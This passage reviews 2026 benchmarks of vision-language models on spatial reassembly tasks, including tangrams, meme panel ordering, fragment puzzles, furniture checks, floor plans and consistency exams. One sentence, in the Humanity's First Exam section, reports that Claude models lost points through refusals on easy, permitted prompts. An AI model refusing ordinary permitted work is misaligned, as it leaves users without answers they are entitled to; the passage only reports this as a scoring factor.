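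Even with the position and angle correct, the size estimates gave an average IoU of only 0.37 to 0.43, depending on the model. For a piece drawn around the right centre, an IoU of 0.4 means that its sides were about 37% too short or 58% too long. An overload of constraints can't explain such a big error on a single shape. Unfamiliar units might, since the right answer depends on what size the testers call 1. In a separate experiment on medium triangles, adding 15 solved examples to the prompt raised the IoU from 0.65 to 0.80, as one would expect if unfamiliar units were part of the problem.

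According to the paper's abstract, the average IoU drops from 0.41 with one piece to 0.23 with two. The drop is smaller in the detailed results, where the six scores average 0.37 for one piece and 0.28 for two when the models had to estimate everything at once. These averages are not quite comparable because the two-piece test supplied the sizes.

Zong and Tan also report that feedback raised the IoU on medium triangles to 0.93. After each of up to six attempts, a program gave the model a measure of how much its piece overlapped with the correct answer. If the best attempt was not good enough, the program moved the piece in small steps and kept any move that increased the overlap. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the program, and a solver facing a new puzzle would not have the correct answer to measure against. The paper also compares the model with children, who it says complete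 tangrams successfully, but it relies on earlier literature and did not test children on the same task.

### Picture sequences

Comic panels can be used to test ordering without requiring models to fit shapes together. In *Order Matters*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,214 multi-panel Chinese internet memes and selected 868 whose joke depends on panel order. They shuffled the panels and asked five models for the reading order, accepting any answer that kept the essential sequence.

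Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 75.2% of the orders and GPT-5.5 57.8%, compared with 19.4% for random guessing. The three open models, each with about 8 or 9 billion parameters, scored 27.4%, 15.6% and 6.1%.

InternVL3.5-8B's score, the lowest of these, is far below chance, most likely because the model mostly repeated the order it was shown. That order was always wrong, since the shuffling never left a meme in an acceptable order. On a subset of about 250 memes, the model scored 92.8% when the panels were already in order and 4.8% when they were shuffled. GPT-5.5 dropped from 92.9% to 51.2% on the same subset, and Gemini from 90.5% to 73.0%.

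Always shuffling the panels into a wrong order also means that the right answer for two panels is always to swap them, so a model could answer correctly without understanding the joke. About a third of the items in the full collection have only two panels, so this could affect the overall scores considerably.

Long memes were much harder. On those with seven or more panels, Gemini scored 24.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 16.0%. The percentages imply only 25 such memes, of which Gemini got six right and GPT-5.5 four. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but both scores are far better than chance, since seven panels can go in 5,040 orders.

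These results are weak evidence about spatial layout. In one of the memes, the first panel introduces two speakers, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, and the last panel has the punchline, "Customer first". A person could put the dialogue in order from a transcript alone. The test does show that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 can compare several images and write out a valid ordering of them. A general inability to produce orderings is therefore unlikely to explain why these models fail on small jigsaws.

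### Broken artefacts

Archaeological fragments are harder to reassemble than ordinary jigsaw pieces because their broken edges wear away until neighbouring fragments no longer meet. Shahar, Elkin and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *The Missing GAP*, created 40,000 puzzles that imitate this damage. They trained a network on the outlines of 958 fragments from Pompeii to generate similar ones. They laid a 3×3 or 5×5 grid over pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and, in each square, kept only what fell inside a generated outline. An average outline covers about 10,600 of the 16,384 pixels in a square, so roughly a third of the picture is missing, mostly along the joins.

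The puzzles are still tidier than fragments from a real excavation, because all the pieces are the right way up, none is missing, and they fit a regular grid.

The older solvers fail on puzzles with this damage. The program by Pomeranz and colleagues put 94% of pieces in the right place on clean puzzles of 432 pieces. Shahar and colleagues ran a program based on it on the 3×3 GAP puzzles, and it placed only 11.6% correctly, about the same as guessing. Once the borders are gone, a solver has to rely on what each fragment shows and how it fits into the whole picture.

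Shahar and colleagues' own program, PuzzleFlow, uses a vision encoder to turn each fragment into a single vector. It compares all the vectors and revises the whole arrangement 20 times, starting from a random one. After training on 14,000 puzzles of each size, it solved 28.5% of the 3×3 puzzles and 0.3% of the 5×5 puzzles. Its piece accuracy was 62.9% on the 3×3 puzzles and 29.1% on the 5×5 puzzles.

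PuzzleFlow can't answer questions in words, but one experiment with it bears on the idea that encoders lose layout. Its encoder was first trained to classify photographs. When Shahar and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the rest of the program, the exact-match score on 3×3 puzzles fell from 28.5% to 7.4%, and piece accuracy fell from 62.9% to 42.2%. The encoder evidently kept some of what the task needs, since 42.2% is nearly four times chance, but further training made it much more useful. The size of the effect may differ in vision-language models, because their encoders were trained differently.

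*GlobalPuzzle* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did far better on the same puzzles by adding a search. Its program keeps 256 complete arrangements at a time. One network suggests which fragment belongs in an empty position, and another scores how plausible the whole assembled picture is. The program combines parts of high-scoring arrangements and makes some random changes, for up to 30 rounds. It solved 68.6% of the 3×3 puzzles and 19.4% of the 5×5 puzzles, taking an average of 9 and 44 seconds respectively on an ordinary graphics card.

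Wang and colleagues then disabled parts of the program to find out what each contributes. The table gives exact-match scores in percent.

| Version | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 68.6 | 19.4 |
| Random scores for assembled pictures | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Random suggestions for empty positions | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| No combining and no swapping | 54.5 | 0.1 |

With nine pieces, the ability to judge a finished picture matters most. A program that has this ability finds a solution about two times in three, even from random suggestions. With 25 pieces, random suggestions almost never come close enough to be worth improving, so the program also needs good suggestions. A vision-language model that writes down an arrangement in one go does not search by suggesting, judging and improving arrangements, which may explain some of the gap between these models and specialised programs.

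The *GlobalPuzzle* paper also compares the program with two general-purpose agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. It reports that the agents need about ten minutes on average for a 3×3 puzzle and can hardly ever reconstruct a 5×5 one. This could be the paper's most interesting comparison, because both models are recent, but it is also the weakest. Wang and colleagues used the agents through their web interfaces and show pictures of individual attempts, but they don't report the number of puzzles or a success rate. They describe the attempts as qualitative case studies that are not comparable with the benchmark scores.

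So there is no reliable figure for how well leading vision-language models reassemble worn fragments. The GAP puzzles have no human score either, although the paper's abstract contrasts earlier programs' low scores with people's high accuracy on jigsaws in general.

### Furniture

Furniture tests provide some of the clearest evidence of improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests whether models can find mistakes in assembled IKEA furniture. According to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, an automatically generated Chinese news brief from September 2026, the test has 60 photographs of deliberately misassembled furniture, and the model has to find the error in each by comparing it with the assembly instructions.

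GPT-6 Astra got about 80% right on a test of sixty photographs. The best model in November 2025 had managed only 28%, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). With so few photographs, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 88%, but chance could not explain the rise from 28%.

The task requires spatial comparison. A line drawing and a photograph may show the same cabinet from different angles, and the mistake may be as small as a bracket facing the wrong way. The result therefore makes it hard to argue that leading models cannot reason about how parts fit together. But the model is given the correct design and only has to find one fault in an almost complete object, without placing any parts, so the result is not directly comparable with a jigsaw score.

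GPT-6 Astra was the fastest model in the test, with a median time of about three minutes per photograph, according to DoNews. Gen-ai.news reports that Epoch AI considers this too slow for an assistant that watches through a phone camera and points out mistakes as they happen.

Results are much less favourable on a different furniture test. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about videos of people assembling furniture, such as which connection came first or which parts end up joined. Its supplement lists 24 pieces of furniture with between 3 and 19 parts. People answered more than 94% of the questions correctly and the best models about 41%, according to *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*, a summary by the radio station 101.5 The Fox. Many of the roughly two dozen systems tested barely beat random guessing.

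The two results are compatible. Chetan and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-5, and the best score from that period on Epoch AI's photographs was low too. Their questions also require a model to track near-identical parts through a video while hands and other parts block the view. A model could be good at finding a misplaced shelf in a photograph and still lose track of which of four table legs someone attached first.

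### Scenes and floor plans

Rebuilding a room from photographs is a looser kind of reassembly task. Each photograph shows part of the scene, and the solver has to combine the parts into one consistent layout.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation*, published a test of this with 840 reconstruction problems, covering rooms, tabletops and streets. The model receives several photographs of a scene in which a box marks each object of interest. It has to give every object's position, size and orientation in metres, using one coordinate system for the whole scene. Wu and colleagues score the answer in two ways:

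- The structure score covers relative layout. It combines which objects are near each other, the overall shape of the arrangement, and the order of objects from left to right, front to back and bottom to top. A random layout scores about zero.
- The metric score covers actual distances and sizes, including whether the whole scene is too large or too small.

GPT-6 Astra came first among 18 models, with 81.4% for structure and 58.7% for metric accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol was next with 71.3% and 41.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7, near the bottom, scored 53.9% and 21.1%. Every model scored higher on structure than on metric accuracy in all three kinds of scene. Wu and colleagues treat this as evidence that models recover relations better than measurements. That is plausible, but the two scores use different formulas, so the size of the gap depends partly on how strict each formula is.

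The high structure score matters more to the question of reassembly than the gap does. GPT-6 Astra can evidently combine several views into a mostly correct arrangement of objects. But the test leaves out some of the work that a jigsaw requires, because each object is named and marked in a photograph, and the photographs show many of the relations between neighbouring objects.

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates perceiving a layout from using it. They asked four models to plan a path through a room to a target, sometimes from photographs alone and sometimes with a map given as a list of boxes. The map was either the model's own reconstruction or the true layout. The table shows the percentage of paths that reached the target without hitting anything.

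| Model | Photographs only | Own map | True map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5 | 35.5 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.6 | 15.6 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.8 | 18.2 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.5 | 11.0 | 66.2 |

When given a correct layout as numbers, the models could usually do the spatial reasoning. Their main problem was getting an accurate layout from the photographs. This counts against the idea that the language part is simply bad at handling spatial information, at least for these models and this kind of planning. It doesn't show whether the encoder lost the layout or the language part failed to extract it from the visual tokens. Planning a path is also a different task from finding an arrangement. Gemini 3 Pro failed on most of the tangram outlines even though it had their exact coordinates.

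In another pair of experiments, models were much better at recognising a good layout than at producing one. Wu and colleagues showed four models two drawings of a scene, one correct and one with objects moved. When the models were also given the photographs, they chose the correct drawing 95.0% to 97.5% of the time. But when GPT-5.6 Sol revised its own reconstruction, its metric score stayed about the same, and adding a drawing of its first attempt did not help. Choosing is easier partly because there are only two options, and the moved objects may have been easy to spot. Still, the contrast matches GlobalPuzzle's result on larger puzzles, where a good judge did not help if the proposals were poor.

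In *Blueprint-Bench 2*, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an AI agent looks at about 20 interior photographs of an apartment and draws a floor plan with the rooms and the doors between them. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next.

On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as people. Gemini 4 Argon follows with 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 with 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.497. Scores have risen fast since the test came out in May 2026, when the best model was GPT-5.5, at 0.362. Several models from earlier that year score no better than random plans.

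Gemini tied with people, but the human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments, while the models' scores come from all 50. If those 12 are unusually easy or difficult, the comparison is skewed, so a fair one would use Gemini's score on the same 12. The human score is also well below 1, the score for a perfect plan, so matching it does not mean that Gemini usually gets the layout right. Some photographs may not show enough to determine how the rooms connect.

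Half of the score depends on which pairs of rooms have a door between them. Andon Labs counts the connections that appear in both the true plan and the answer, and divides by the number that appear in either. If an apartment has six connections and the agent draws six, of which four are right, there are eight different connections and the result is 4/8, or 0.5. Most of the rest depends on the number of rooms and doors and how the doors are distributed. Only 5% depends on orientation, and a plan that is rotated or mirrored as a whole loses no points.

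This makes the test closer to adjacency accuracy with direction ignored than to piece accuracy. An agent that consistently confused left and right could still get a perfect score, as a mirrored 2×2 jigsaw does. The test still requires a model to work out how separate views fit together. At its release, all the models scored about 90% on the number of rooms, and the weaker ones fell behind mainly on identifying which rooms connect. Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise recognised the pieces of a photograph better than it placed them. Gemini 4 Carbon's score suggests that newer models have narrowed that gap considerably, at least for rooms.

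## Repeat runs, reworded questions and ambiguous pieces

A single right or wrong answer on these tests can be a misleading measure of a model's spatial ability. A puzzle may have several good solutions when the answer key lists only one. A model may also work out the layout correctly but misunderstand the wording of the question, or guess correctly once and fail on the next attempt.

### Pieces that can be swapped

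Suppose the top two quarters of a photograph show only clear blue sky. Swapping them makes no visible difference, but the answer key accepts only the original order. Even a perfect solver has to guess their order, so it will get an exact match half the time and an average piece accuracy of 75%.

Li and colleagues raise this objection to jigsaw tests with straight cuts, where a low score could reflect arbitrary labels instead of poor reasoning. How much it matters depends on the pictures. In *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching*, Min and Gomes (2026) studied an extreme case, small images of handwritten digits on a blank background. When they cut these into 4×4 grids, the median puzzle had 5,040 perfect solutions, which is the number of ways to place seven identical blank pieces in seven positions (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). On 6×6 grids, the median was about 6.4 quadrillion.

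The standard version of this test adds faint random noise to the pixels, which makes every piece technically unique. Min and Gomes trained a specialised program, not a vision-language model, to solve these puzzles. With the noise, it matched the answer key exactly in 3.0% of the 4×4 puzzles and had a piece accuracy of 63.5%. When they removed the noise and counted any arrangement that formed a perfect picture as correct, it solved 92.5%.

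The 63.5% is close to the expected score of a program that solves the picture but can't use the noise. Such a program would place the nine distinct pieces correctly and shuffle the seven blank ones, putting one blank piece in its labelled position on average, for a score of 10 out of 16, or 62.5%.

Some solvers still do poorly when every perfect picture is accepted. An earlier program had a piece accuracy of 58.5% on the noisy puzzles, only five points lower. On the puzzles without noise, it produced a perfect picture in 0.1% of attempts, but it had to work without the search procedure that helped it on the noisy ones.

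Few photographs have as much blank space as a handwritten digit. Lyu and colleagues also removed ambiguous pictures from their test, and people wrote out the correct order for 94.1% of the four-piece puzzles. Ambiguity therefore lowered a careful solver's score by at most about six points, which is far too little to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 30.0%.

The interlocking pieces in JigShape address the objection more directly. Each join has its tab on a randomly chosen side, and a solver can swap two plain pieces only if their corresponding edges have the same shapes. Two pieces from the middle of the puzzle have four interlocking edges each, so the chance that they match is one in 16. Border pieces from different sides never match, because their flat edges face different ways.

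This protection is weaker on large grids. A 256-piece puzzle has 196 middle pieces but only 16 possible combinations of tabs and blanks, so each combination occurs about 12 times. If two pieces with the same combination come from the same stretch of empty sky, they differ only slightly in the picture. Li and colleagues used a conventional solving program to confirm that every puzzle has a unique solution, but such a program can in principle use differences too faint for a person to notice.

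Interlocking pieces also let a model succeed without relying much on the picture. After training on JigShape puzzles, Qwen3-VL-8B placed 97% of the pieces correctly on 4×4 grids, but only 10% when the pieces had straight edges. A high score on JigShape is better evidence that a model can match shapes than that it understands the image. Most leading models' low scores are easier to interpret, because each puzzle has a single solution and so interchangeable pieces can't be the cause.

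### The same layout, asked about in eight ways

Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, removed almost every difficulty except the wording. Their test, TableTest, has 4,032 computer-drawn pictures of two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. They asked three small open models about left and right in eight ways. All three models named the objects correctly at least 96% of the time when each object appeared alone.

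As a control, Khemlani and colleagues asked the same questions but replaced the picture with a written description. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models on seven of the eight question types. The eighth type, not shown, adds an irrelevant option, "inside of", to the first type.

| Question | Llama 3.2, picture | Llama 3.2, text | Idefics2, picture | Idefics2, text |
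|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A to the left or to the right of B? | 98 | 98 | 85 | 100 |
| Is this statement true or false? | 86 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Name the object on one side of the table | 88 | 98 | 89 | 97 |
| Choose a true statement from four | 86 | 93 | 84 | 95 |
| Fill in "left" or "right" between two named objects | 74 | 93 | 84 | 100 |
| Choose a false statement from four | 44 | 85 | 43 | 86 |
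| Fill in both objects around "left" or "right" | 26 | 96 | 39 | 88 |

Llama 3.2 answered 98% of the direct questions correctly, so it must have been getting the layout from the pictures. Yet when it had to complete a sentence by filling in both objects, it got both right only 26% of the time. It scored 96% in the same format when it had a written description, so the format was not too hard for it. Depending on which type of question they used, a researcher could have concluded that Llama 3.2 had a nearly perfect grasp of left and right or almost none.

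The text descriptions state which side each object is on, so the text scores show only that the models understood the instructions. Even so, the contrast supports the idea that the language part can receive a layout and fail to use it, because the models would have done badly on the direct questions too if the encoder had lost the positions.

An average can also hide the fact that a model ignores the picture. The third model, InstructBLIP, scored 52%, close to chance, when it had to fill in "left" or "right". It was right 92% of the time when the answer was "left" and 12% when it was "right", so it must have been answering "left" nearly every time.

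The order of the options also affected accuracy. On the direct questions, the three models together scored 88% to 89% when the true relation came first and 66% to 70% when it came second, though Llama 3.2 did well in either order. Khemlani and colleagues suspected that the models favoured whichever relation was listed first. They tested this by putting "inside of" at the front of the list, but accuracy did not fall as expected, so the cause remains unclear.

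Khemlani and colleagues warn against treating a model's score on one prompt as a measure of its general ability. Their evidence comes from models with 7 to 11 billion parameters that were available by April 2025, and newer or larger models may be more consistent.

### With and without answer options

Jigsaw scores fell sharply when Lyu and colleagues stopped giving models a set of possible orders to choose from. *SpatiaLab* made the same comparison on a wider range of spatial tasks, using 1,400 questions about everyday scenes, each in a four-option and an open version. Across 25 models, accuracy was 23 points lower on average without the options, and *SpatiaLab* concludes that multiple-choice questions alone can overestimate spatial ability.

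Lucky guesses could account for much of the drop. A model that knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest will get a quarter of the remaining 60% right, for a total score of 55%. Reversing this calculation gives an estimate of how many answers a model knew. The table compares that estimate with the open scores, in percent.

| | Four options | Estimate without lucky guesses | Open answers |
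|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.3 | 39.1 | 40.9 |
| o4-mini | 53.2 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 33.4 | 33.6 |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9 | 39.9 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.9 | 31.8 | 24.6 |
| People | 87.6 | 83.4 | 64.9 |

For the three proprietary models, guessing explains the whole drop, and the two formats seem to measure the same knowledge. The two open models lose more than guessing explains. InternVL3.5-72B has the highest score of any model with options but is more than 17 points behind GPT-5-mini without them. InternVL3-78B, an older model in the same family, had the same problem with jigsaws.

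People also score lower on the open questions, by much more than guessing can explain, so these questions must be harder, or the grading stricter, even for someone who sees the scene properly. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the models' open answers and agreed with most human graders only 88% of the time. InternVL's low open score is therefore weak evidence that it lacked the spatial knowledge its multiple-choice score suggested.

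### Four versions of a question, six runs of each

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested much newer models for consistency. They wrote 544 prompts, 316 of them with an image, that people should find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that keep the same task but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture. They ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools.

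The usual score is the share of single tries that succeed. The strictest score estimates how likely a model is to get 16 runs all right, four for each of the four prompts in a family. Suppose a model runs each prompt six times and gets 23 of the 24 runs right, for a single-try accuracy of 96%. Three prompts have no wrong answers, so any four of their runs will all be right. The fourth prompt has one wrong answer, and only five of the 15 ways to pick four of its six runs avoid it, so its chance is 1/3. Multiplying the four chances gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, so the family scores 33%. Two mistakes on the same prompt would reduce the score to 7%, and three would reduce it to zero.

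The next table gives single-try accuracy and strict scores, in percent. Spatial prompts involve relative position, hidden objects, geometry, or following an object through a series of moves. Vision prompts cover skills such as counting objects, naming colours and following arrows.

| Model | Single tries, all prompts | Strict, all families | Strict, spatial | Strict, vision | Strict, mathematics |
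|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 73.1 | 69.9 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 74.3 | 62.4 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 55.8 | 51.5 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 46.5 |

On the spatial families, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.1% (uncertainty range 78% to 100%) and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.3% (56% to 89%). There are only 27 such families and the ranges overlap, so the size of the gap is unclear. The Claude models also lost some points for reasons unrelated to vision, namely refusals and answers cut off by length limits. If these had counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5's overall strict score would have been 67.4%.

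A low strict score could come from occasional slips or from prompts that a model never gets right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, its 97.8% accuracy would have given it about a 70% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row. Its actual strict score was 92.4%, so its mistakes were concentrated in a few prompts, which it failed nearly every time. For Claude Fable 5.2, the same calculation gives 34%, while its actual strict score was 73.7%. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

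Models that consistently failed one prompt usually passed its other versions, which they should also have failed if they lacked some basic ability. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had trouble with only one of the four prompts. Different models also tended to fail the same one. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, compared with 11 in 324 runs for the other three versions combined.

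A mistake in the answer key could cause the same pattern, but Kelly and colleagues checked that family by hand and found no ambiguity in it. More likely, some feature of that prompt makes most models fail. GPT-5.5's successes on 16-piece jigsaws were also concentrated in some of the puzzles. A model's spatial score may therefore depend heavily on which pictures the researchers chose, and a model's failure on one picture is weak evidence that it will fail on another.

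The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they filtered the variants similarly. GPT-5.5 was one of those five models, so its overall strict score of 51.7% is not a fair baseline for measuring progress since then. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after Kelly and colleagues finished writing the prompts. Most of the pictures are AI-generated, so they may differ from ordinary photographs.

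Four people attempted each of 315 candidate originals and got 80.3% right. Kelly and colleagues then dropped each family unless at least three of the four people had solved its original. They also dropped families with unclear wording or answers. On the remaining 136 originals, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score on the whole set. People have no strict score because nobody tried the variants or repeated a question. If mistakes were random, a person with 90.8% accuracy would have about a 21% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row.

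In the original candidate set, people did best on vision prompts and worst on mathematics and language, while models did best on mathematics and worst on vision.

### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the cause of each wrong answer. It attributed 73% to visual perception, including 31% to a misjudged position, direction or path in an image and 23% to miscounting. Gemini 4 Carbon independently labelled the same cases and attributed 72% to perception. However, both models had also taken the exam, and people only spot-checked the labels. The shares also depend on the mix of questions, since an exam with fewer pictures would have produced fewer perception errors.

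In 40% of the cases that Claude labelled, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In a jigsaw scored by exact match, one such error would make the whole answer wrong. But none of the prompts is a reassembly task, so the exam doesn't measure how often such errors occur in jigsaws.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 open questions about images and videos. Viewers have to infer the answers, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and Guo and colleagues excluded questions that a closer look at the picture would settle. People got 93.1% right overall and 94.9% on the physical and spatial questions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models, scored 53.6% both overall and on the physical and spatial questions. Without the images and videos, its overall score fell to 6.6%, so its correct answers were rarely just guesses from the wording.

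Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, 41% to a failure to infer something the picture does not show, and only 5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. The share for perception is lower than Kelly and colleagues' 73%, but the results do not conflict because the two tests selected their questions so differently. It is more surprising that perception was still the most common cause, since Guo and colleagues' test excluded purely perceptual questions.

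This is partly because Guo and colleagues define perception broadly, including judgments of size, direction and alignment that others might call spatial reasoning. On questions about whether something would fit or work, misjudged size or fit caused 62% of the failures. Another 22% came from treating objects that overlap in a flat image as if they were lined up in depth. On questions about what someone would see from another position, the most common errors were about which way things were facing (28%) and lines of sight (23%).

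*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. For models that write out their reasoning, it separated finding objects in a picture from reasoning about their spatial relations, and found that spatial reasoning was the bottleneck. These results are easier to reconcile if locating a car is treated as a separate skill from judging whether it would fit into a gap. Locating objects was apparently not what held models back, while judging fit counts as perception in one study and could count as spatial reasoning in another.

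Labels based on answers also can't show where in the model an error arose. If Llama 3.2 names the wrong object on the left, a judge who sees only that answer would probably call it a perception error, even though the model can give the correct relation when asked directly. An error labelled as perception could therefore come from the encoder or from how the language part uses the encoder's output.

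Guo and colleagues ran four models as agents that could inspect the images and videos again. On the same questions, total failures fell from 944 to 759, and failures from missing an important visual cue fell from 154 to 110. Errors from mistaking overlap for alignment in depth barely changed, from 102 to 101. Looking again evidently helped the models find details they had missed, but not work out depth from a flat image.

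## Longer reasoning, tools and step-by-step feedback

In most of the tests so far, a model answers after one look at a fixed picture. If that is why models fail, their scores should rise when they can reason for longer, use tools to examine the picture, or see a new picture after every move. Researchers have tried all three, and the results vary widely.

### More reasoning about the same picture

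Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much. In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models at low and high reasoning effort. The table gives strict scores in percent, with low effort first. A strict score counts a family of questions only if the model gets all 16 runs right.

| Model | Mathematics | Spatial | Vision |
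|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 → 97.5 | 67.9 → 73.1 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 → 98.3 | 72.3 → 90.1 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 22.1 → 56.8 | 35.9 → 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8 → 75.2 | 50.8 → 55.8 | 51.9 → 51.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 → 93.3 | 50.4 → 62.4 | 62.1 → 47.9 |

Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low reduced its reasoning from about 6,600 tokens per answer to 29. Its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics but only 3.1 on vision. Strict scoring magnifies small changes, and Carbon's accuracy on single tries over the whole exam fell from 95.6% to just 90.9%.

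The contrast is less clear in other models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained almost 20 points on vision from high effort, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14. Averaged over the 18 models, high effort added only 1.9 points on counting objects and 2.0 on following arrows and pointers, but 28.5 on questions with strict rules about the answer. Scores on the three kinds of spatial question rose by between 13 and 19 points. Longer reasoning therefore helps with spatial questions, many of which take several steps. The spatial category can also include scenes described in words, which may account for part of the gain.

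A little reasoning can improve scores much more than further reasoning does. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with no reasoning, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort. On spatial questions, its score kept rising with effort, from 4.8% to 24.0% to 34.6%.

The most direct comparison for jigsaws comes from JigShape, in which Li and colleagues ran Grok 4.2 with and without reasoning. On 16-piece puzzles, medium reasoning raised its piece accuracy from 6.90%, about the same as guessing, to 11.97%. On 64-piece puzzles, reasoning made almost no difference.

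GPT-5.5 also reasoned before answering and did far better than Grok on the 16-piece puzzles, so the gap between them must have another cause. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 without reasoning, so it is unclear how much its performance depends on it. On an easier puzzle, which involved choosing the order of four quarters, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score nearly doubled when Lyu and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode.

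### Why reasoning cannot restore a missing detail

In the usual design, the encoder processes the picture once, before the model writes anything. The model can shift its attention between visual tokens as it reasons, but the tokens don't change. Suppose two pieces of sky differ only in a faint streak of cloud at one edge. If the tokens for that edge don't record the streak, the model can't recover it by reasoning longer. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, nothing calculated from the tokens can contain more information about the picture than the tokens do. Reasoning can only add general knowledge about what scenes usually look like.

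A detail can also be present in the image tokens but missing from the written reasoning. Suppose the model describes piece 2 as "blue sky" and piece 5 as "blue sky, some cloud", then reasons from those descriptions. They don't show whether the cloud continues into piece 2. The model has to go back to the image tokens to check, and if it produces "blue sky" again, more reasoning repeats the mistake.

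Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exam for Active Observers* that 20 dots scattered over a picture have 190 pairwise relations (20 × 19 / 2), far more than a short description can hold. Their test, ActiveVision, uses pictures in which the answer depends on many such details, so a model that describes the picture once and reasons from that description will usually fail.

ActiveVision, published in July 2026, has 85 questions of 17 kinds. Some require counting, for example the separate fields in an aerial view. Others require following a rope through a tangle or comparing shapes in different parts of the picture. A program draws each layout exactly, and an image generator then makes it look like a photograph. This second step could change the correct answer, but three people averaged 96.1%, taking about 34 seconds per question, so the answer must have stayed the same in nearly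 all the pictures.

GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the six models, with nine questions right (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 got three right. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 got two right (2.4%), no better than when Zhang and colleagues removed the picture. Raising its reasoning to the maximum brought it to nine but cost nearly 100 times as much per question. Spending 31 times as much per question on Claude Fable 5's reasoning did not make it more accurate.

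The mistakes also help explain why reasoning helped so little. In the counting tasks, models missed a larger share of the objects in more crowded pictures. When asked to spot differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 answered "none" nearly every time at medium effort and above. In three tasks that required listing the points or regions along a path, models usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none completed a path in any of the 18 sets of runs. If they had gradually lost track of the path, the errors would have come later.

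### Swapping pieces and looking again

The *LLM Jigsaw Puzzle Benchmark*, an online hobby project, lets models correct their mistakes. The model sees a shuffled picture with a labelled grid and replies with one or more swaps, such as exchanging the pieces at "1,1" and "1,3". A program carries out the swaps and returns the new picture. The model has up to 12 turns for a 3×3 puzzle, 17 for 4×4 and 20 for 5×5.

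The project's *Benchmark Results*, from January 2026, cover 20 images per grid size. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with final piece accuracy in brackets.

| Grid | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 95 (96.7) | 85 (93.3) | 20 (47.2) |
| 4×4 | 40 (76.9) | 25 (71.9) | not tested |
| 5×5 | 0 (46.4) | 10 (49.2) | not tested |

The models also received the finished picture, which turns the task from reconstruction into matching. In an ordinary jigsaw, a solver has to work out where a piece goes from the other pieces, and one mistake can lead to others. With the finished picture, the solver can take each piece separately and look for the square that matches it, without comparing edges, inferring the whole scene or making many decisions fit together.

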